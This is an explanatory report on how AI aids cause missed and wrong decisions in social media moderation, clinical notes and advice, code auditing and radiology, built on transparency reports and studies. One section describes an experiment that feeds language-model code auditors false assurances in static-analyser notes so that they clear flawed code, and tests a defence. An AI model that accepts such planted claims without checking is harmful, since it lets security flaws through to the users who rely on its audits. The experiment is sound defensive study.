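Social media platforms triage far more material than hospitals do, and they let software make many of the final decisions. In breast screening, software may clear a mammogram without a radiologist reading it, but a person still decides which women to recall. On social media, software can leave a post up or take it down without a moderator looking at it. Moderators see only the posts that the software selects or users report.

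### From upload to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes Facebook's process. When someone uploads a post, software compares it with material that Facebook has already found to break its rules, and typically removes the post if it matches. An AI model also assesses posts, and leaves them alone, shows them to fewer people or removes them. It sends some to moderators, giving priority to posts that may be severe violations, are spreading quickly or probably break the rules. A moderator then decides whether each of these posts breaks the rules, and the person who posted it can usually appeal.

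| Step | How a harmful post can stay up | How a harmless post can come down |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | The score is low, so no moderator sees the post | The score is high, so the software removes the post unseen |
| Queue for moderators | The post waits behind others while people keep viewing it | Does not happen at this step |
| Moderator's label | The moderator overlooks the harmful part, or sees it and judges it acceptable | The moderator judges it a violation |
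| Appeal | Nobody complains, or the platform rejects the complaint | The poster doesn't appeal, or loses |

When software gives a harmful post a low score, its misclassification becomes a human omission, as it does when software gives a low score to a mammogram with cancer. But a post, unlike a mammogram, also reaches users, who may report it and give moderators another chance to catch it. User reports help much less when everyone who sees the post welcomes it, as with an offer of illegal drugs in a group of buyers.

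The share of moderation work done by people depends on the kind of violation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Type of violation | Items removed | Share that software removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
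| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% |

People made most of the removals for bullying and threats, where the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. The automated share may be low because the software found these posts and passed them to moderators, or because it missed them until users reported them.

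### No biopsy for a post

There is no test for whether a post is hateful that is equivalent to a pathologist's examination, which can usually settle whether a lump was cancer. Platforms therefore judge their software and moderators against the decisions of other moderators. Platforms also usually write the rules that determine what counts as a mistake. According to the European Commission, 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions, rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

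The rules also change. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it came with signs of a threat. A change like this can reverse the correct label for a post even though nobody has misread it. People who dispute a removal are alleging a misclassification if they say that the moderator missed the irony, but not if they say that the rule shouldn't cover such posts at all.

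*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish ministry analysis by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites a survey of 3,046 Danes in which two-thirds disagreed that social media companies are best placed to decide what to moderate.

### Prevalence, proactive share and appeals

To estimate what it has missed, a platform can have people label a sample of its content. Platforms use the term "prevalence" for the share of violating content in the sample, usually weighted by views. This measures what people still saw despite moderation, whereas prevalence in a screening programme measures the cancers present before anyone looks for them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the format of DSA reports, requires a measure of this kind.

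Prevalence is the most useful public measure of missed violations because it is estimated from a sample of posts that can include ones neither software nor users flagged. It doesn't distinguish between posts that a moderator wrongly cleared and posts that no moderator saw. Its accuracy also depends on the people who label the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose after the company trained its labellers to recognise violations more accurately. The labellers had presumably been missing some of the same content as the moderators.

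The proactive share is easier to misread. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before people reported it. Posts that nobody found are not in the calculation at all. In this invented example, the same number of violating posts go up each year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
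| Removed before anyone reported them | 600 | 540 |
| Removed after a user's report | 200 | 60 |
| Never removed | 200 | 400 |
| Proactive share | 75% | 90% |

The software finds fewer violating posts in the second year, and twice as many stay up. The proactive share still rises, because the platform now removes far fewer posts after reports. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and found 92% of them before anyone reported them. Those figures don't show how many scam advertisements it never removed.

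Successful appeals reveal some wrong removals. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The 30% rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. Many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. Meta also restores some content because circumstances have changed, so not every reversal corrects an error.

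Appeals reveal far less about harmful posts that the software misses than about posts it wrongly removes. In its September 2023 DSA report, TikTok (2023) called the outcomes of users' appeals against automated removals the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. A harmful video that the software left up produces no such appeal. The DSA lets people complain when a platform refuses to act on their report, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that hears disputes about content left up as well as content removed. Both routes can expose a harmful post that was wrongly labeled, but only after someone has noticed and reported it.

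User reports can also show what the software let through. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and moderators reviewed all of them except duplicates. About 19% led Facebook to remove or restrict something. The rest include unfounded complaints and violations that moderators mislabelled, in unknown proportions. For the second half of the year, the Danish analysis found that Facebook took 9 actions per 100 reported items, compared with 53 at YouTube and 64 at X. The gap is large enough to justify examining a sample of Facebook's rejected reports, but it doesn't measure Facebook's miss rate, because the platforms may receive very different reports.

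### Meta's narrower filters

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations instead of scanning for all violations. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported the post. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to the statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

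Requiring filters to be more confident before they remove content reduces wrong removals but increases misses. Narrowing what the filters look for makes them miss even obvious violations. For example, a mild insult stays up if no filter scans for it and nobody reports it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half after the change, while prevalence stayed largely the same for most problem areas. The digital rights organisation SMEX objects that a platform which looks for fewer violations will naturally make fewer wrong removals. Simple arithmetic supports the objection:

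wrong removals = all removals × (1 − precision)

Precision is the share of removals that are correct. If a platform halves its removals and precision stays the same, it halves its mistaken removals without judging posts any more accurately. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. Those figures are global and the halving of mistakes was in the United States, so they can't be matched exactly, but a fall in removals on that scale could explain much of the improvement.

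Precision is a better test of whether removals became more accurate. Meta first published global precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta counted over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

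Meta also reports the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten only because it counts all posts, and nearly all of them are harmless posts that nobody tried to remove.

Precision can rise because the software has improved or because the threshold has been raised, and only a measure of misses can distinguish the two. The measure Meta publishes is prevalence, but changes in it are hard to interpret because the company has given so many different explanations for them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an increase in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to changes made to reduce mistakes, which is the expected trade-off. The next quarter, prevalence increased on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. At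 the end of 2025, it fell on Facebook from about 0.19% to 0.15% after Meta adjusted its detection software. By the second quarter of 2026, it had risen again to between 0.20% and 0.21%, and Meta cited world events.

Each explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check any of them without the samples. Meta describes the latest rise as 0.05% on both platforms, but this is a relative increase of about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram.

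### Error rates in the 2026 reports

In early 2026, platforms published the first DSA reports in a common format, covering July to December 2025. They had to give the precision, recall (also called sensitivity) and accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) of their automated moderation. In principle, the reports separate wrong removals from misses.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms. Most look excellent, but Facebook's recall was only 52% and YouTube's was 0.15%. TikTok's recall of 94% does not necessarily mean that its software misses far less than Facebook's.

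The figures themselves suggest otherwise. Suppose a share *p* of the content in a test breaks the rules. The software's misses then make up *p* × (1 − recall) of all decisions, and its wrong removals make up *p* × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these are all of its errors, or 1 − accuracy. Solving for *p* gives:

p = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

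Applied to the published figures, this formula gives a rough idea of what each platform counted.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about three-quarters |
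| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about three-quarters |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have measured their software on something like ordinary content, in which violations are rare. Pinterest, X and TikTok seem to have used collections made up mostly of violations. A collection that is 96% violations probably consists of content the platform had already caught, so recall calculated from it would leave out the violations the platform never found. The high share of violations doesn't in itself raise recall.

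A second clue comes from Social Media Today, which reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same number as TikTok's recall. TikTok's "recall" may therefore be the share of its removals that software made without a person, which would measure automation rather than how much violating content the systems miss.

These estimates assume that each platform calculated its three figures from the same content. Snapchat's figures can't have been, because no mix of violating and harmless content would produce them. They may be averages across countries or systems, and other platforms' figures may have the same problem.

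YouTube's software automatically caught one or two of every 1,000 violations, yet it was 98.9% accurate because violations were rare. The most likely reason it caught so few is that it usually passes suspected violations to people, and that YouTube counted those as misses. For advertisements, which YouTube reported separately, the software caught 99.96% of violations.

The regulation causes some of the confusion. It requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on content that the software did not remove. Platforms must explain how they calculated the figures but can choose their own method. Trujillo and colleagues also found that only four of the eight platforms broke the figures down by language, as the rules require. The others could miss far more content in Latvian than in English without their reports showing it.

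Even a sound figure for recall describes only one step of moderation. At the reported rate, Facebook's software would remove 520 of 1,000 violating posts, along with about 22 harmless ones. Suppose moderators see half of the other 480 and label 85% of those correctly (both numbers are invented). They would remove 204 and wrongly clear 36, and the 240 they never see would stay up. Omissions would then make up 240 of the 276 violating posts that remain, and perfect moderators who saw the same posts would catch only the other 36.

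### Language models in place of moderators

Platforms are now automating more of the moderators' work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" with more advanced models. Meta had said in December 2025 that large language models would reduce the need for human review in areas that are easy to automate. The company says people will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts.

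Meta's early tests cover both kinds of error. In one, AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and the rate of mistakes fell by over 60%. Changing the threshold for flagging posts could not have achieved both, so if the comparison was fair, the models were better at telling violations from harmless posts. In another, a model stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. For impersonation of well-known people, Meta says only that user reports fell by 80%, which is weaker evidence because users don't report an impostor who fools them.

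All of these results come from Meta, which has not published the number of posts, the definition of a mistake or the tests in which the models did worse. Meta says it switches to a model only after the model has consistently beaten the existing system. This rule is sensible, but its benchmark is the judgement of Meta's most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers tend to make the same mistake, a model that repeats it will be counted as correct.

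Meta is also beginning to use AI to measure the results of AI moderation. In March 2026, it said that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, it credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% to 0.07%. Some of that fall could come from the change in measurement, because a model that misses a violation during moderation may also miss it in the sample used to measure prevalence. Meta doesn't say whether it uses the same models for both. A sample labelled by people who hadn't seen the model's answers would show how much of the fall was real.

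TikTok relies more on automation than the other large platforms whose removals are described here. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, writes that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024. These figures don't show whether software replaced those moderators or whether users now see more harmful videos.

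### The posts that are left for moderators

Filtering software removes obvious violations most easily, so a larger share of the violations that reach moderators are borderline. In an invented example, moderators recognise 98% of obvious violations and 75% of borderline ones, and receive 500 of each. They wrongly clear 135, or 13.5%. If software first removes 450 of the obvious violations, the moderators wrongly clear 126 of the remaining 550, or 23%. Their error rate rises by more than two-thirds, although they make fewer mistakes and are as skilled as before.

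Violations are also far more common in a filtered queue than in a random sample of posts. If the prevalence effect applies to moderators too, they should overlook fewer violations and remove harmless posts more often.

Some moderators also get help with individual posts. Meta's 2025 DSA report says that Facebook's reviewers may have notes explaining what certain words mean and a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. The highlights work like prompts on a mammogram and could fail in similar ways. A hurried moderator may skim past a threat that has no highlight because it contains no listed word. A moderator may also take a highlighted slur as a reason to remove a post that quotes the slur to object to it.

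The platforms' figures don't show whether either error happens. Meta describes the highlighting tool but gives no results for it, and its model tests compare software with people rather than people with and without an aid. The EU's reporting format makes information on human reviewers' accuracy optional. A useful experiment would give moderators the same posts with and without highlights, including harmful posts that the tool leaves unmarked and harmless posts that it marks, and count the errors on each type separately.

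The closest controlled evidence is the experiment with emissions figures, in which online workers caught wrong digits far more often than misapplied written rules. Moderators spend much of their day applying written rules, many of them longer and more contested than those for emissions. If the pattern carries over, moderators who check an AI's labels will catch errors from misread words much more often than errors from misapplied policies.

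## What do language-model assistants leave out, and who notices?

A summary can keep part of a case from a doctor, just as a filter can keep a whole post from a moderator. Language models now write up consultations and answer clinical questions, and a busy reader may use the result without opening the original. If software fails to mark a tumour on a mammogram, the tumour is still visible to the radiologist, but if a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the page shows the doctor that it is missing.

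Such an omission does harm only if the reader fails to make up for it. Let *o* be the chance that the model leaves out an important fact, and *q* the chance that the reader recovers it from memory, from the patient or from the original record. Then:

P(fact is lost) = o × (1 − q)

If the model leaves an allergy out of a consultation note, the doctor who held the consultation may well remember it when checking the note an hour later, but a colleague who reads the note six months later can't, because they weren't there. Suppose the model omits 5% of important facts (an invented number). A reader who recovers 80% of the missing facts still loses 1% of the important facts, while a reader who recovers 10% loses 4.5%.

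A false statement in a summary, often called a hallucination, is a separate problem that gives the reader something to check. A reader who acts on the statement without checking it makes a commission error, while a reader who fails to notice that information is missing makes an omission error.

### Gaps and false statements in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues counted both kinds of error in notes based on transcripts of mock primary care consultations (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare ways of instructing a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The per-note figures below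 are calculated from their counts.

| | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Reported rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

There were nine times as many omissions as false statements, but the reported rates make omissions look only about twice as common. This is because the omission rate is a percentage of transcript sentences and the false-statement rate is a percentage of note sentences, and transcripts are much longer than notes. Transcripts also contain greetings and repetition that don't belong in a note, so the model must have left out more than 3.45% of the relevant sentences.

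Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, which is true of a single error, but omissions were so numerous that they made up 77% of all major errors.

Major false statements were most common in the plan for treatment and follow-up, while more than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem and another 35% concerned their history, medicines or family. A doctor who checked only the plan would miss most of the major omissions.

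In one series of experiments, revising the model's instructions reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 61 to none, while false statements went from 4 to 3. Another change, which required the model to extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, increased major omissions from 24 to 47 and major false statements from 4 to 25. The improvements may be smaller on new consultations, because the researchers revised the instructions repeatedly and compared the versions on the same transcripts. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which used the original instructions in its own product.

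In one experiment, clinicians' own notes contained slightly more false statements than the model's but fewer omissions. If that holds more widely, a clinic that replaces doctors' notes with a model's would get slightly fewer false statements but more omissions, which readers can't see in the note.

Counts from other studies are hard to combine with these. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports an average omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6% for single models advising on strokes. A system of several cooperating models reduced these to 24.5% and 20.6%. Advising on strokes is a different task from summarising conversations, and results vary widely even for summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites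 a review in which only one of 30 such studies analysed the risks to patients. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covered 100 visits and two older GPT models, errors had a low potential for harm on average.

### Advice with something missing

Researchers can check a summary for omissions by comparing it with its source, but to check advice they first have to decide what a complete answer contains. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM* for 100 cases modelled on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take, and three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each one from 1 (harmful) to 9 (necessary). A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended one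 rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme rating.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. They also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the advice. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

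One case shows why omissions are harder for a reader to catch. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. A doctor can see Gemini's recommendation and question it. If a model had advised cancelling the dose without mentioning an allergist, nothing in its answer would have alerted the doctor to the missing referral.

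The 80% is close to the 77% in the clinical notes, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks and the definitions of a serious error are so different. Wu and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers. It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The 80% also depends on how many necessary and how many harmful actions are on the list. The result is still a warning against judging medical advice only by whether its statements are true.

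What a model leaves out can depend heavily on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers, while Anthropic's Opus scored 0 and three other models 0.2. In one emergency scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 0 and Opus scored 1.2. A hospital that tested a model only on emergencies could badly misjudge what the model omits on other topics.

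### Good suggestions that doctors left out

Doctors can also omit something the model gave them. Wu and colleagues asked 101 US doctors in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine to write plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use only conventional references, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied between doctors. The researchers graded the plans the same way as the models' answers.

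Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many of the models did alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. Doctors also made up for some of GPT-5.4's omissions by including appropriate actions it had not suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model.

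The plans look the same whether a doctor missed a cue by not reading to the end of a long answer or misclassified a suggestion by reading it and judging it unnecessary. Some doctors may also have agreed with a suggestion but thought it too routine to write down. The grading penalised that, although no patient would have suffered.

GPT-5.4's advice contained only its own mistakes and none planted by the researchers, so the trial can't show how often doctors would catch a given error. To measure *q*, researchers could delete a necessary action from a random half of the answers and count how many doctors added it themselves. They could also measure commission errors on the same cases by replacing the action with a harmful one in another group.

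### An assistant that checks the clinician's work

A language model can also comment on a clinician's own record instead of replacing it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads the record and responds at several stages of a visit, while the clinician makes every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the clinician must read and acknowledge.

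An AI tool can alert clinicians to signs they have missed. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

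| Stage | Relative fall in errors | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | about 36% | about 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | about 55% | about 48% |

Clinicians with the tool made fewer omission and misclassification errors, including missing tests, missing details in the history and wrong main diagnoses. Errors fell most in history-taking, where the typical failure is not asking or examining. This resembles the colonoscopy results, in which aids helped more with detection than with classification. But the stages don't cleanly separate omissions from misclassifications, since a diagnosis error could be a wrong diagnosis or a second illness that the clinician overlooked.

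The raters saw only the records, so they couldn't tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or failed to write down the answer. For example, the tool issued a red alert when vital signs were missing from the record, which would improve the record even if the clinician had already measured them. Some of the 32% may reflect better note-keeping. A stronger check needs a judge who can also examine the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), on-site doctors at two Nigerian clinics assessed health workers' plans from before and after a model's feedback.

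Penda's clinicians also ignored many good warnings at first. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the tool invisibly for the comparison group to measure the same rate there. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who couldn't, although Penda's reviewers found the warnings generally sound. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. A clinic that only installed the software might not see the reductions in the table.

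OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial at Penda that tested whether patients did better. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that blinded reviewers again found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant, according to the medical news site ReachMD.

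The trial doesn't show that the avoided errors were harmless. Only about 200 treatments failed, so by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, and two weeks is too short to show the benefit of finding a heart defect. Still, the trial means that nobody should convert the fall in rated errors directly into a number of patients saved.

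### When the reader is another language model

In software security, developers often run a static analyser, which examines code without executing it, and pass its notes to a language model that decides whether the code is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the notes are wrong. They used 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program), each pair containing a version with a security flaw and a repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

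The flaw was often a missing check, such as a test that a number is within the permitted range. In notes on some of the flawed functions, Liu and Gao falsely stated that the check existed and cited a particular line. In notes on some of the repaired ones, they falsely stated that it was missing. A model could refute either claim by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note can't explain the difference in results.

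| Model | Flaws found: true notes | Flaws found: false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | Repaired functions cleared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

In seven other models, false assurances reduced detection by up to 19 percentage points, and the drop was significant in four. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations and improved it in two. Each comparison covers fewer than 100 functions, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

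Accuracy alone can also mislead here, because a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move when it receives a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted the verdicts in the direction of the note:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The asymmetry is zero if false assurances and false alarms are equally persuasive, and positive if false assurances are more persuasive. In the seven further models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts on flawed functions by 11 points on average. False alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions by 6 points, even though they suggested the functions were vulnerable. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% CI 0.10 to 0.24).

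The models' written answers suggest why. After a false alarm, a model typically found the check in the relevant line and rejected the note. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact. The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but seldom did so unless asked. This failure is closer to a missed cue than to a misclassification, although confirming that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that is present.

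### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao used this result to design a remedy. They first asked the model to check every note against the code, then asked for its verdict in a second request that listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not worsen results when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

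The 12-point gain was larger than the loss it was meant to reverse, since false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's detection by only 6 points compared with true notes on the same new pairs. The extra gain may have come from the list of refuted notes, because listing a supposed check as nonexistent amounts to a correct alarm at the exact location of the flaw. Removing the refuted notes without comment helped less in earlier tests, which fits this explanation. In ordinary use, an analyser's false assurances won't all concern the one operation that matters, so the benefit could be smaller.

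Telling the model to be careful was less reliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the functions used to develop the idea. On other functions, the increase was 8 points and not statistically significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note had no effect on its own.

### A false assurance is not silence

The models behaved like mammography readers who missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing, since both seem to have searched less because of the aid's output. But a false assurance is an explicit wrong label, like "benign" on a malignant tumour, so a model that accepts it makes a commission error even though the result is a missed flaw.

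Liu and Gao also tested a condition closer to omission. They gave two DeepSeek configurations true notes that covered only operations unrelated to the repair and didn't mention the flaw. Accuracy was practically the same as with no notes. This suggests that omitting the flaw did less harm than a false assurance, but the accuracy figure combines flawed and repaired functions, so fewer false alarms could hide a fall in detection. In a pilot with 30 pairs, however, deepseek-chat did worse when the notes took the form of a checklist. It judged five or six pairs correctly instead of ten, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list.

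With experience, people may learn to relax when an aid is silent or to ignore its alarms. The models in the experiment began each audit with no memory of earlier ones, so they could develop neither habit. They also saw the complete function every time, whereas the reader of a clinical summary may have only the summary.

A false denial in a clinical note can be harder to catch than an omission. Of the 191 false statements that Asgari and colleagues found, 56 were negations, meaning denials of something relevant from the consultation. A note with no entry for allergies might prompt a careful doctor to ask the patient, while "no known allergies" gives that doctor a reason not to. In several prompts, the researchers instructed the model to write "not mentioned" where the transcript contained no information. This makes a real gap visible, but if the patient did mention an allergy and the model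 overlooked it, "not mentioned" is false and the next doctor has little reason to check it.

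## Which ways of using an aid reduce one error without adding the other?

Liu and Gao improved a model's security audits without changing the model or the misleading notes it was given, by making it check the notes before giving a verdict. Hospitals can also change how people use software without changing the software, for example by hiding its output until a radiologist has read the image. Such a change can reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so it needs to be tested for both.

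### AI before or after a first judgement

An aid can show its output as soon as a case opens, after the person records a first judgement, or only when the person asks for it. In principle, waiting for a first judgement keeps the aid from influencing the person's own search. If a radiologist searches the whole mammogram before any marks appear, the marks can't draw attention away from an unmarked tumour, and a lack of marks can't make the search seem unnecessary.

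Kunar compared these arrangements in two experiments, each with 20 people who had no medical training but had practised recognising a few cancers on mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software put a red box around 60% of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20% and showed no box for the other 20%. The cancers were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, so most misses probably happened because people had not looked at the cancer.

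| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | At once | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | After a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Showing the boxes only on request prevented many false alarms but led to more misses. Participants asked for the boxes on 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. Someone who has overlooked a cancer doesn't know they need help. Help on request makes more sense for judging a spot the person has already noticed, as in the mammography experiment by Hupse and colleagues.

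In this experiment, showing the boxes only after participants had given a first answer reduced misses overall, but the gain came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6% when the boxes appeared from the start), and their results for cancers without a box did not differ significantly. If an aid seldom marked the wrong place, the extra misses among correctly marked cancers could outweigh the gain.

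The gain is uncertain, because participants said only whether there was a cancer, not where it was. Kunar suggests that a box appearing late convinced some of them that the software had found something they had missed. Answering "cancer" counted as correct even if the box was in the wrong place and the participant had never seen the tumour.

People may also search less carefully at first if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the software's marks appeared than they did without the software.

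*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested when to show the AI's flags to 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The next table covers the findings on which radiologists are most likely to agree, because those have the most reliable reference diagnoses.

| | Missed: AI at once | Missed: AI after first judgement | False alarms: AI at once | False alarms: AI after first judgement |
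|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 11% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| AI incorrect | 27% | 25% | 41% | 36% |

When the AI was wrong, radiologists who had judged first made slightly fewer errors of both kinds, but there were so few radiologists that the difference could be due to chance. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements after seeing the flags, although the AI was more accurate than they were. People who almost never revise a first judgement avoid the aid's mistakes but also lose most of its help. Across all findings, the radiologists who judged first missed 17%, and those who had not missed 16%.

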